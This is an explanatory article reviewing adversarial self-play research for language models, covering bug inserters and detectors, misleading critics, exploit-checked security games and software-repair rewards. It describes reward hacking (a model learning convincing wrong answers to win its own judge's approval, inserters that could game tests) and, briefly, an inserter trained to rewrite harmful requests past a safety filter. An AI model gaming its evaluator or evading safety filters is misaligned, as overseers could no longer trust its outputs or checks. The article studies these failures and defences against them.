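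The check can also make the opposite mistake and count a correct rewrite as an error. This might happen because the step is unhelpful and the solver fails to recover, or by chance. If the solver made four attempts from each step, a rewrite that left it with a 30% chance of success per attempt would still score 0% about a quarter of the time. A detector that rightly passed such a step would be penalised.

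### One model that corrupts and repairs its own reasoning

*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) introduces GASP, a version of the game that drops the separate validity check and rewards both roles based only on the final answer. A single model plays both a *polluter*, which corrupts part of a correct solution, and an *agent*, which has to continue from the corrupted text and still get the right answer.

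The game uses competition problems that the model had solved in four out of four attempts. The system cuts a correct solution at the start or after 25%, 50% or 75% of its length, and the polluter rewrites roughly the next tenth. The agent gets 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it isn't, and the polluter gets the reverse. Because the agent can already solve the problem, a harmless edit usually gets the polluter nothing, so the reward partly serves as a validity check. However, it doesn't ensure that the edit is false, so a confusing passage that makes the agent fail would get the same reward as a mathematical error.

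Learning to recover is difficult at first because the agent almost never succeeds. The training method compares 64 attempts at the same corrupted solution, and if all of them fail, it has nothing to prefer. If *p* is the chance that one attempt recovers, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>64</sup>.

With *p* at 0.1%, this is only about 6%.

Li and colleagues therefore added examples of repairs. They showed the model the original and corrupted passages side by side and asked for a repair of one to four sentences. They then trained the agent to write that repair after seeing only the corrupted passage. Training on repairs that the model wrote itself worked much better than training on repairs by GPT-5. They attribute this to the model already giving its own wording a fairly high probability, so a small update is enough to make it common.

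The most relevant test is MR-GSM8K, where a model reads a solution to a grade-school problem, finds the first wrong step and explains the mistake. These are the scores on the full benchmark:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 16.2% |
| Trained polluter, no repair examples | 19.2% | 28.7% |
| Polluter not trained for its role | 22.4% | 33.0% |
| Trained polluter, GPT-5's repairs | 25.9% | 38.7% |
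| GPT-5 as the polluter | 56.0% | 68.5% |
| Full GASP | 59.3% | 72.7% |

The paper's headline scores are higher (92.8% and 95.1% for the full method) because they cover only problems the model could already solve reliably.

Training the polluter made a difference of about 37 points for the smaller model and 40 for the larger. But GPT-5 came within about four points of the trained polluter without ever learning from the agent's mistakes. The agent seems to have needed a capable opponent more than an adaptive one. A small model can evidently become a capable opponent through the game, which is useful if no stronger model is available.

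The improvement may depend partly on the test setup. Before training, Qwen3-4B recovered from only 8.9% of GASP's corrupted grade-school solutions, but Phan and colleagues found that the same model recovered from 63% of the mistakes they inserted. Each of those mistakes was a single wrong sum at the start of the reasoning, while GASP's mistakes covered a longer passage and could come late.

The polluter also inserts a narrow range of flaws. Its prompt requires it to alter existing numbers wherever it can, for example by changing 10 − 1 = 9 to 10 − 1 = 8, and not to add whole sentences in such cases. This keeps the edits readable but rules out most misread conditions and missing cases.

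GASP helped much less with the model's own mistakes. When Li and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B its wrong solutions and told it they were wrong, training raised the share it corrected from 4.2% to 10.7%. The same model recovered from 98.7% of GPT-5's corruptions on problems it could solve reliably. The model's own mistakes come from harder problems, which may explain part of the gap. Li and colleagues report no false-alarm rate either, but accuracy on uncorrupted problems rose from 84.9% to 93.7%, so training did not make the model reject so many correct steps that it solved fewer of them.

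### A critic that invents errors

*Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the *critic-discernment game*, which is mainly about false alarms. The game introduces false criticism instead of altering the solution. A prover solves a problem. If its answer is right, a *misleading critic* claims to have found a mistake. If its answer is wrong, a *helpful critic* points out a real one. The prover has to decide whether to change its answer without being told which critic it is dealing with.

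The misleading critic wins if the prover abandons a correct answer for a wrong one, and the helpful critic wins if the prover corrects a wrong answer. The prover gets a reward for ending with the right answer, with a bonus if it was right from the start. Both critics get the same prompt, which says the answer is wrong, so that the prover can't tell them apart by style.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each player on its successful attempts. A misleading critique counted as successful only if it fooled the prover in at least three of four responses. The prover's training data contained equal numbers of correct first answers, rejections of false criticisms and successful corrections.

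After two rounds, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy at judging individual steps in its own solutions rose from 55.4% to 67.5% on MATH500 problems and from 64.4% to 69.3% on grade-school problems. The test contained 200 correct and 200 incorrect steps, and GPT-4o had located the natural mistakes. The smaller gain could be luck, given how few steps were tested.

The researchers also asked the model to recheck its answers without a critic. On grade-school problems, training more than halved how often the model changed a right answer to a wrong one, while it corrected wrong answers about as often as before. Both versions of the model had also received the same extra training in checking their work.

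Their controls show how much each critic contributed. In the table, F1 combines precision and recall into one score, and the last two columns give the percentage-point change in overall accuracy after the model checked its answers.

| Training | Step errors, grade school (F1) | Step errors, MATH500 (F1) | Effect of checking, grade school | Effect of checking, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 64.4 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
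| Correct solutions only | 75.4 | 67.4 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| Helpful critic only | 76.2 | 68.9 | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| Misleading critic only | 76.2 | 69.7 | −0.5 | −3.0 |
| Both critics | 76.9 | 71.4 | +0.7 | +1.4 |

Ordinary training on correct solutions, with no critics, accounts for nearly half of the gain in finding step errors. Adding the misleading critic to the helpful one raises the F1 score by only 0.7 and 2.5 points. The misleading critic matters more when the model checks its own answers, where only the prover trained with both critics did better on both sets of problems. Wang and colleagues suggest that a prover trained with one kind of critic learns either to trust all criticism or to ignore it.

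As in *SPC*, training against a weak adversary helped little. In one early example, the prover correctly works out how far Amelia has left to go after driving 907 kilometres on Monday and 582 on Tuesday. The misleading critic objects that she might have driven the two distances in the opposite order, then admits that the total would be the same. The prover's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 49.4% to 49.0% after the first round and rose to 51.7% only after the second, when the misleading critic had learned to make more convincing objections.

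## What changes when every inserted bug is checked by running the code?

An inserter that has to prove each bug with a working exploit can't earn a reward for edits that don't change what the code does, whereas BugLab's inserter could. Pahwa and colleagues built a security game with this rule. After training, their detector found 23 of 172 real, published vulnerabilities, while a version trained only on labelled examples found 10. But the game covers only the kinds of weakness for which somebody has already written an exploit, and most of the detector's warnings would still be wrong in ordinary use.

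### How an exploit decides the reward

Before training, Pahwa and colleagues test the spots where the inserter could work. They weaken one spot in a copy of a real web application and run a program that tries to exploit that kind of weakness. They keep the spot only if the exploit works on the weakened copy and fails on the original. This gave them 60 spots in Grimoire, an open-source bookmark manager, covering seven classes of weakness, such as missing permission checks. A wider version of the game adds six applications and five classes of business-logic mistake, such as letting a customer alter a price, for a total of 186 spots.

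The exploits exist before the inserter starts training, and the inserter can't change them. If it wrote the exploit as well as the bug, its easiest way to win would be to write an exploit that always reports success.

In each round, the inserter receives up to three source files, a class of weakness, and a patch that completes a small development task. In 70% of rounds, it has to edit the patch so that it also introduces one weakness of that class. In the other 30%, it has to make a harmless edit of about the same size, so authorship gives nothing away. Four detectors with frozen weights then review the result, and the inserter earns the product of validity and evasion described earlier:

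*R* = *F* × (1 − *q*).

*F* is 1 if the patch builds, passes the tests, still completes the task and matches its label when the system runs it, and 0 otherwise. To match the label, the exploit must work on a flawed patch, and every exploit must fail on a clean one. *q* is the detectors' average confidence in the correct verdict. In a worked example by Pahwa and colleagues, the four detectors put the probability that a flawed patch is vulnerable at 0.81, 0.62, 0.74 and 0.55. The average is 0.68, so the inserter's reward is 0.32.

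There are two kinds of detector. One reads only the patch and the files it touches. The other explores the whole repository with up to 40 commands and also has to say where the weakness is. For this second kind, each detector's confidence is multiplied by a location score:

*ℓ* = ½ × (1 if it finds both ends, otherwise 0) + ½ × (similarity of its path to the true one).

The two ends are the place where outside input enters the application and the operation where that input does harm. If a detector is 90% sure of a weakness but misses both ends and half matches the path, its location score is 0.25, so it contributes 0.23 to the average instead of 0.9. The system records which code runs when the exploit succeeds, so nobody has to label these places by hand.

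The same formula applies to clean patches, where *q* is the detectors' confidence that the patch is clean. The inserter therefore gets the most reward for clean patches that look suspicious, so the detectors practice on the cases most likely to cause false alarms.

### What a cheaper check would have let through

Pahwa and colleagues compared real exploits with an alternative they could have used, a static analyser, which looks for dangerous patterns without running the code. Of the 600 patches they compared, the exploit failed on 191, and the analyser flagged 35 of those (18%) as vulnerable. The analyser missed 19 of the 409 patches on which the exploit worked (5%).

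A game that relied on the analyser would have rewarded the inserter for those 35 patches. The problem would probably grow during training, because those rewards would teach the inserter to produce more patches that the analyser misjudges. Pahwa and colleagues didn't train a detector using the analyser as the check, so we don't know how much less accurate it would have been.

Running every patch is slow. One training run with the patch-reading detector takes about eight hours on a machine with four graphics processors, which are busy for less than two of those hours. Most of the remaining time goes to building, testing and attacking the application.

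A strict check can also leave the inserter with nothing to learn from. Two inserters get the same task, and the game compares their rewards. If both patches are invalid, both get zero reward and neither inserter improves. When 70% of patches are valid, this happens on at least 9% of tasks (0.3 × 0.3). If only 25% were valid, it would happen on at least 56%. Pahwa and colleagues therefore first train the inserter on public examples of vulnerabilities. When they skipped this stage for both players, only 6% of patches passed the check, and the detector's final balanced accuracy on new applications was 54.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

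### Why a single pair gets stuck

Pahwa and colleagues report that with one inserter and one detector, play collapses onto a single strategy and both sides stop learning. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever has just worked. If one style of bug gets past the detector, the inserter soon writes mostly that style, and the detector learns to recognise little else. By then the inserter rarely tries anything different, so it has few successful alternatives to build on. This differs from the cycling described earlier, in which the players keep moving between strategies.

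To address this, Pahwa and colleagues train four inserters and four detectors. The members of each group share one frozen language model and differ only in a small set of added weights, about 0.1% of the total. Every 50 rounds, the system removes the weakest member of each group and replaces it with a new one made by copying and altering stronger members. The ranking depends on both a member's results and how much it differs from its nearest peer, so an inserter that imitates another is more likely to be removed. After training, they keep only one detector.

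Having several inserters also gives each one a better learning signal. Suppose one inserter earns 0.32 on a task and another earns 0.68 on the same task against the same detectors. Training credits the first with 0.32 − 0.68 = −0.36 and the second with +0.36. If each reward is the sum of a part *d* that depends on the task and a part *e* that depends on the inserter, the subtraction removes *d*:

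(*d* + *e*<sub>1</sub>) − (*d* + *e*<sub>2</sub>) = *e*<sub>1</sub> − *e*<sub>2</sub>.

An inserter then gets no credit for being assigned an easy task. The more common method subtracts an average over many different tasks, so an inserter's credit still depends partly on which task it was assigned.

The comparison also adds noise, since the other inserter's reward varies too. If *m* inserters share a task and their rewards have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the learning signal, relative to the usual method, is

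(1 − *ρ*) × *m* / (*m* − 1).

With two inserters, the predicted variance is below 1 only if the correlation *ρ* is above ½. Pahwa and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.60, for which the formula gives a variance of 0.80, and they observed a variance of 0.77.

### How much did each part help?

They tested the patch-reading detector on four applications it wasn't trained on, written in Go, PHP and Elixir. Its main training application, Grimoire, is in TypeScript. The table shows balanced accuracy.

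| Training | Grimoire | Unseen applications |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 55.9% |
| Labelled examples only | 74.0% | 59.3% |
| Game against a frozen inserter | not given | 60.8% |
| One co-trained pair | 81.0% | 61.4% |
| Four separate pairs, with a vote among their detectors | 83.2% | 62.2% |
| Groups of four, usual learning signal | 85.4% | 62.5% |
| Groups of four, compared on the same task | 87.0% | 64.8% |

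The full method beats training on labelled examples by 5.5 points on unseen applications. The detector trained against a frozen inserter still gained 1.5 points, so Pahwa and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they conclude that the full method's gain "vanishes against a frozen opponent".

Surprisingly, training one inserter and one detector together did only 0.6 points better than training against the frozen inserter, a difference that could easily be chance. An adapting opponent seems to have helped much only in a group. Even then, moving from one pair to groups of four added just 1.1 points with the usual learning signal, while comparing inserters and detectors on the same task added another 2.3.

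Keeping the group varied mattered too. When Pahwa and colleagues stopped replacing weak members and stopped rewarding difference, accuracy fell to 63.6% and five of 12 training runs collapsed, compared with one of 12 for the full method. They count a run as collapsed if, for example, the detector accepts nearly everything or the inserter's patches become almost identical in style.

The detector's 64.8% may come partly from surface cues. Pahwa and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on surface features, such as the size of the edit and how many conditions it adds or removes, and it scored 57.9%. On matched pairs of flawed and clean patches, though, the detector judged both correctly 41% of the time, compared with 12% for the simple classifier and 25% expected from random guessing.

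The alarm threshold that suited Grimoire was evidently a poor fit elsewhere, and the detector could probably have done better with a different one. At a threshold that flags 10% of clean patches, it caught 53% of the weaknesses in unseen applications, for a balanced accuracy of 71.5%.

The trained detector, which has 7 billion parameters, beat the much larger Claude Opus 4.8 by nearly 16 points on Grimoire, the application the detector trained on, and by about 4 points on the unseen applications. Opus scored 71.2% on Grimoire and 60.4% on the others. Its weights stayed fixed, but it could keep notes on what had worked.

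In new applications, the detector did better on some weaknesses than others. It scored 68.0% on path traversal (tricking an application into opening the wrong file), which involves a recognisable file operation in any language. It scored 61.7% on missing permission checks, where it has to notice that code is absent. Training on the wider set of applications raised the score for missing permission checks to 69.0%.

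### Did the inserted bugs get harder to find?

During training, the inserter's bugs became harder for a frozen detector to find. The initial detector missed 19% of the initial inserter's valid bugs and 37% of the trained inserter's. Over the same period, the detector's balanced accuracy against the initial inserter rose from 62% to 89%.

The inserter's evasion rate against the current detector stayed flat, averaging 14%. Given the gains against frozen opponents, this suggests that both players improved at about the same pace and had not stopped learning. Pahwa and colleagues also tested inserters and detectors saved at different points in training against each other. Early detectors missed 38% of late inserters' bugs on average, while late detectors missed 5% of early inserters' bugs. The late detectors had therefore not forgotten the older styles.

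The initial detector is closely related to those the inserter trained against, so these bugs might be harder only for that family of detectors. A second game, in which the inserter rewrites harmful requests to get past a safety filter, gives some evidence against this. Against WildGuard, a filter that took no part in the game, the inserter's success rate rose from 12.4% to 27.8%. The co-trained filter let through 9.3% of the trained inserter's attacks, and a filter trained against a frozen inserter let through 18.6%. A classifier judges validity in that game, so the result may not carry over exactly to code.

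### What it found in real software

The unseen applications contained only inserted weaknesses. To test the detector on naturally occurring ones, Pahwa and colleagues used VulnGym, a benchmark of published vulnerabilities in 23 repositories, none of which they used in training. The detector explores a repository and gets credit only if it locates both ends of the vulnerability to within five lines. All the detectors below start from the same 9-billion-parameter model. The two middle counts were calculated from published percentages.

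| Training | Vulnerabilities found, of 172 |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Labelled examples only | 10 |
| One co-trained pair | 14 |
| Groups of four, usual learning signal | 16 |
| Groups of four, compared on the same task | 18 |
| The same, with the wider set of applications | 23 |

The detectors rank in the same order as on inserted weaknesses, which is good evidence that training in the game improved detection in real code. It is weaker evidence that the inserter's adaptation caused the improvement, because the comparison doesn't include a detector trained against a frozen inserter. The detector that learned only from labelled examples also had no further training, so some of the gap may come from extra training of any kind.

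Most of the benefit was in finding where outside input enters. On 43 difficult targets, the fully trained detector found the right file for 17 entry points, compared with 6 after training on labelled examples. The best published result, from a different model, was 13. But fewer than one in ten of the entry points the detector named were correct. In the full search, it found only one of the 31 hardest vulnerabilities, while an untrained model three times its size found four and the strongest published system found seven.

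### Weaknesses the game can't teach

The inserter can only vary how a weakness appears in the code. A person chooses the classes of weakness in advance, and each class needs its own exploit. Pahwa and colleagues note that this excludes weaknesses that take several steps to trigger or build up over several patches. The restriction has one advantage over BugLab's game, where the inserter came to favour argument swaps. Here a fixed sampling rule sets how often each class appears, so the inserter can't change the mixture.

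A "clean" label also means only that none of the prepared exploits worked. Reviewers manually checked 60 clean patches and judged that two arguably weakened security, both in ways that no exploit covered. A detector that correctly flagged such a patch would lose reward.

Clean patches are also far rarer in the game than in ordinary work. On Grimoire, the trained detector catches 84% of weaknesses and flags 10% of clean patches. If 5% of patches contained a weakness, 30.7% of its warnings would be correct, and if only 1% did, 7.8% would be. On the unseen applications, it catches 53% of weaknesses at the same false-alarm rate, so about 5% of its warnings would be correct if 1% of patches contained a weakness.

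### Should a bug that nobody can find earn the most?

Pahwa and colleagues' formula gives the full reward of 1 to a bug that all four detectors confidently miss (*q* = 0). This suits a security game, because a real attacker would also want its bugs to go unnoticed. Other systems give such a bug no reward, or even a penalty, on the grounds that the opponent can't learn from a task it can't solve.

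Whether that is true depends on the opponent's task. When the opponent repairs bugs, each attempt either passes the tests or fails, so if every attempt at a bug fails, training has no success to reinforce. GASP's agent had this problem at first.

Pahwa and colleagues' detector gives a probability instead. If *u* is the probability it assigns to the correct verdict, the main part of its reward is proportional to

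½ × [1 − (1 − *u*)²].

A detector that assigns a 10% probability to a real bug scores 0.095, and one that assigns it 20% scores 0.18. Both have missed the bug, but training can still favour the second because it scored higher. Detectors can therefore learn from a bug that all of them miss.

The exception is a bug that the detector can't find from the information it has. A detector that reads only a patch and the files it touches may lack the code that makes the patch dangerous. The inserter would still earn the full reward, because an exploit proves that the bug is real without proving that the detector could have found it. The detector could only learn to distrust patches that look similar.

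### Rewarding bugs of medium difficulty

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* describes a repair game, Self-play SWE-RL, that penalises bugs nobody can fix. One language model both inserts and repairs the bugs. As the inserter, it explores a project, works out how to run the tests, and writes a bug that makes some of them fail. It also removes or weakens tests so that the remaining ones no longer reveal the bug. As the repairer, it receives the broken project and the original versions of the removed or weakened tests, which show what the code should do.

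The system checks each bug by running a chosen set of tests. These must pass on the original project, and enough of them must fail once the bug is in place. The system then restores the edited files one at a time. If restoring a file doesn't make any failing test pass, the system rejects the whole attempt, because that file wasn't needed for the bug.

The repairer usually makes eight attempts at each valid bug. If *s* is the share that succeed, the inserter earns

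- −1 if the bug is invalid,
- −0.8 if *s* is 0 or 1,
- 1 − 1.8*s* otherwise.

The reward for a bug is highest, at 0.78, when the repairer fixes it in one of eight attempts. The reward is 0.10 when the repairer fixes it in four of the eight, and −0.8 when the repairer never fixes it.

An inserter can't aim for exactly one success, because luck affects the number of repairs. Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding. The inserter's average reward is then

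1 − 1.8 × [*p* + (1 − *p*)<sup>8</sup>].

The inserter's expected reward is highest when (1 − *p*)<sup>7</sup> = 1/8, or *p* ≈ 0.26, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt fixes the bug. The paper reads a value of around 0.2 from a graph. If *p* = 0.01, all eight attempts would fail 92% of the time, so the bug is a poor choice for the inserter even though it can be fixed.

The repairer improved by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 harder ones. It beat a model trained in the same software environments on issues and tests written or selected by people. OpenAI withdrew its support for both benchmarks in 2026, so comparing models on the same benchmark is more informative than the scores themselves.

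However, the shaped reward made almost no difference. In a control run, the inserter earned +1 for any valid bug and −1 for an invalid one, whatever the repairer did, and the repairer ended up nearly as good. The researchers suspect that the share of successful repairs is too noisy for the inserter to learn much from. For example, a bug with the ideal 26% success rate would, by chance, earn −0.8 about 9% of the time and 0.78 about 26% of the time.

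Training on fresh bugs seems to matter more than rewarding the inserter for difficult ones. A repairer trained only on bugs saved from earlier games did worse than one that kept playing. Because the two roles share their weights, the inserter changes as the repairer learns, even if its reward doesn't depend on the repairer's results.

How much the repairer learned also depended on the inserter's prompt. When the prompt only asked for bugs, the inserter made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. The repairer learned more when the prompt asked the inserter to remove larger pieces of code, and most when some prompts instead asked it to undo past changes to the project.

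A reward for medium difficulty can also go wrong in theory. The inserter in Self-play SWE-RL helps write the tests, so it could write one that fails at random three times in four. Every repairer would then succeed about a quarter of the time, and the inserter would earn close to its best possible average without teaching the repairer anything. Pahwa and colleagues avoid this by choosing their exploits in advance.

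An inserter could also find one kind of task whose difficulty is easy to adjust. The paper's example is long multiplication, where the inserter adds more digits as the solver improves, and the solver never practises anything else. The researchers don't report seeing either strategy, but they advise against training the inserter long enough to find them. They would rather keep it close to its original instructions and base its bugs on a wide range of real projects.

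### Checking whether somebody else can fix it

An inserter's reward can separate impossible bugs from bugs that are merely too hard for the current repairer if a second model tries them too. PAIRED, a method that Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses this idea to generate training tasks. Its reward is an estimate of *regret*, the gap between the best score that anyone could get on a task and the score that the learner gets. Nobody knows the best possible score, so another agent's score stands in for it:

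regret ≈ (other agent's score) − (learner's score).

If a task is impossible, both agents and the task's designer score zero. The designer also scores zero if both agents find the task easy. It scores highest on tasks that the learner can't do yet but the other agent can.

*SWE-growth* applies a related rule to software repair. It trains a student model with help from a frozen *teacher*, which is a stronger model in the main experiment. A trial with 63 generated bugs showed why the student needed a teacher. In four attempts at each bug, the student failed every time on 47 and succeeded every time on 3, so 50 of the 63 gave it no mix of successes and failures to compare. The teacher repaired 17 of the 47 at least once.

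The inserter earns

*R* = *V* × *U* − (1 − *V*) × *c*.

*V* is 1 if the bug is valid and 0 if it isn't. The penalty *c* is 1 for an edit that wrecks the project, 0.4 for one that breaks the rules, and 0 for one that leaves the target tests passing. *U* is 1 if the bug is useful for training the student, which can happen in two ways. If the student fails all four attempts and the teacher succeeds at least twice, the student studies the teacher's repairs. If the student has mixed results and the teacher succeeds more often, the student learns by reinforcement from its own attempts.

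The next table compares what the reward for a valid bug would be under each rule. In the full-evasion column, a successful repair counts as a detection.

| Student succeeds | Teacher succeeds | Full evasion | Medium difficulty | Regret | *SWE-growth* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.00 | −0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | 75% | 1.00 | −0.80 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 25% | 75% | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.25 | −0.35 | 0 | 0 |
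| 100% | 100% | 0 | −0.80 | 0 | 0 |

Only the rules that use a teacher treat the first two bugs differently. The full-evasion rule rewards both, and the medium-difficulty rule penalises both, even though the student could learn from one of them.

Using a teacher to set the inserter's reward also creates problems. If the teacher can always repair a certain bug and the student never learns to, the gap between them stays open and the inserter can keep earning the same reward. *SWE-growth* cites earlier work in which such tasks halted learning. The inserter earns nothing for a bug the teacher can't repair, even if the student could have repaired it.

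The student's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 31.7% after two rounds of play. A version of Self-play SWE-RL with the same starting model reached 29.1%, or 29.9% when it also learned from the teacher's repairs. The differences are small, and the published margins of error come from testing the trained models repeatedly, not from repeating the training. *SWE-growth* also changed both the inserter's reward and the choice of bugs for the student to practise on, so the reward alone may not explain the 1.8-point lead over the version with a teacher.

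The choice of bugs seems to matter. In one test, the researchers chose bugs by the gap between two frozen models instead of the gap between the teacher and the current student, and the student scored 28.2% after the first round rather than 30.2%. A bug that was useful earlier in training may now be too easy for the student, and a fixed gap doesn't reflect that.

Training the inserter under this rule made its bugs easier. The student repaired 8.7% of the untrained inserter's bugs in all four attempts and 24.0% of the trained inserter's. For the teacher, the figure rose from 39.1% to 60.0%. Of the bugs the student repaired in some attempts but not others, the teacher did better than the student on 6 of 10 from the untrained inserter and on all 9 from the trained one. The samples are small, but the results fit the reward, which favours bugs that the student is ready to learn from. Pahwa and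 colleagues' inserter, which gets the highest reward when every detector fails, produced harder bugs after training.

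## What goes wrong when nothing outside the game says which answers are correct?

The games described so far all determine correctness using something other than the detector's verdict: a known answer, a set of tests, a working exploit or, in BugLab, the assumption that the original code was right. Without an outside standard, a wrong solution that the detector accepts earns the same reward as a right one, so training makes such solutions more common. If the detector also learns from its own verdicts, the accepted mistake becomes a training example of correct work, and nothing in the game corrects it.

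In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured this problem in school mathematics. After two rounds of training, the detector passed 94% of the answers it read, but only 20% of them were right.

### A model that marks its own work

In Zhou's main experiment, the language model Qwen3-4B answered each grade-school problem four times. The same model then acted as a *judge*, a detector with no training in finding mistakes. It decided whether each answer was right without using an answer key. Training made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

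Nobody told the model to insert flaws or gave it extra reward for wrong answers. But Zhou made it answer without its usual reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and gave the judge many wrong answers to assess.

Zhou tested the result on 1,319 new problems, using known answers that the model never saw in either role. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. A control run instead rewarded answers for matching the known ones. Its accuracy rose by about three points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed, so the inflated pass rate came from rewarding the judge's approval.

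The size of the gap depends on how often the solver is wrong. If *a* is its accuracy, *t* the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and *f* the share of wrong ones, then

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *f* − *a* × (1 − *t*).

The gap can never exceed 1 − *a*, however bad the judge is. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, it got 83.6% of a related set of problems right, so the gap could be at most 16.4 points, and the measured gap was 8.6 points.

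A higher pass rate could also mean that the judge had become more lenient. To check this, Zhou had a frozen copy of the original judge grade answers to 128 problems, written before and after training. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 89%. It rose from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion-parameter version and from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion-parameter version. The number of wrong answers barely changed, so the mistakes had become more convincing. The wrong answers that passed were shorter on average than before and neatly set out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

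This doesn't happen every time. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both solver and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five training runs but not in the other two.

### Do other judges notice?

Zhou also showed the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers to judges that had taken no part in its training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
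|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all agree | 44% | 55% |

After training, the three model families all accepted 255 answers that they had not all accepted before, including 117 that none of them had accepted. Zhou calls this a shared blind spot. The model's answers change during training, so this presumably compares answers to the same problem.

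Before training, all three judges already accepted the same 44% of the wrong answers. Much of the overlap after training also comes from how lenient each judge is on its own. If their errors were independent, all three would have accepted about 497 of the same wrong answers, but they accepted 581.

Other research has found that strong models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more overlap among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges that had to pick the better of two responses. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much independent evidence as

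*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

judges whose errors are unrelated. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, but their correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4. A majority vote among them was right 93% of the time, compared with 92% for the average member. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference.

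### What this means for an inserter

Zhou's model learned to make convincing mistakes simply from being rewarded for approval. An inserter rewarded specifically for undetected mistakes has a stronger incentive to find them, so it is likely to exploit any blind spots in the detector.

But the result doesn't show that a game with an inserter fails in the same way, because Zhou's judge couldn't learn from the answers that fooled it. In a bug game, the validity check identifies a flaw even if the detector misses it, and the detector then trains on that flaw. In the score-only game that Kirchner and colleagues ran, the prover was also rewarded for approval alone, but the detector retrained on correctly labelled solutions after each round and generally became harder to fool.

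Also, the mistakes in the experiment were natural rather than inserted, although training favoured the most convincing ones. The experiment therefore can't show whether an inserter would produce similar mistakes.

### Making the judge answer first

Several obvious defences failed. When Zhou told the judge to recompute the answer and reject anything doubtful, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. Training Qwen against a Llama judge left a 40-point gap between pass rate and accuracy. Training Qwen to satisfy all three families at once raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%, and a larger judge outside the training accepted 85% of them, up from 56%.

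Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was shown was the defence that worked. When the judge did this with the shown answer still visible, it accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers. Hiding the shown answer until the judge had solved the problem worked about as well, and the judge still accepted 97% of the correct answers.

A judge that solves each problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. Here the same 4-billion-parameter model solved 93% of the problems when it could reason, which limited false acceptances to 7% and made the judge's own answers, in effect, a fairly accurate answer key.

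Having a judge write its own solution first works only if the judge can do the task. Zhou tested this on programming problems by taking the program a judge rated highest out of 16 and running hidden tests on it. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, writing a solution first reduced the gap between approval and test results from 38 to 23 points. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

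Some of the benefit may come from extra thinking time. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved the problem first could reason for up to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text), while the judge that scored an answer it was shown could write at most 256. The method also needs answers that a program can match exactly, so it doesn't apply directly to a detector that has to find a bug in a large project.

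When Zhou used the solve-first verdict as the training reward, the verdict accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The model's accuracy stayed about the same, so the better reward prevented convincing mistakes but did not make the model better at mathematics.

### Can a model's own votes replace an answer key?

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a detector could rely on signals such as consistency when the correct answers aren't known. A common way to measure consistency is to treat a model's most frequent answer across repeated attempts as correct. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%. The wrong answer will usually be the most frequent, and training on it makes the model give it even more often.

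*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tested training on majority votes instead of true answers. Performance improved at first and then fell sharply, while the votes became less accurate. Training was stable when the researchers removed the wrong votes, which suggests that those votes caused the decline. Removing them isn't a usable remedy, though, because identifying them requires the true answers.

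*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same rise and fall with other rewards that a model derives from its own confidence or from agreement among its answers. These rewards strengthen whatever answers the model already favours, so they help only if those answers tend to be correct. Collapse was avoidable when the training set was small.

### When the answer key contains the mistake

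Running a program shows what it does without relying on a judge's opinion, but the program itself may be wrong. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, tested which mistakes can be corrected by running code.

Their system has no inserter. One model, Qwen3-4B-Base, writes programming tasks, attempts each one eight times, and trains on attempts that match an answer key. They first looked at a mistake the model already made. Python rounds a number halfway between two integers to the even one, so `round(54.5)` gives 54, but the model usually predicted 55. The table shows how often it made this kind of mistake after three rounds with different answer keys.

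| Answer key | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61% | 62% |
| Output from running the program | 4% | 4% |
| Model's predicted output, kept only if running the program agrees | 16% | 19% |
| Model's predicted output, unchecked | 67% | 42% |
| Output from running the program, but no tasks that expose the mistake | 37% | 56% |

Both answer keys that relied on running the program helped in both runs. Filtering out predictions that didn't match the program's output worked nearly as well as using that output directly, but it also discarded over 40% of the unrelated tasks.

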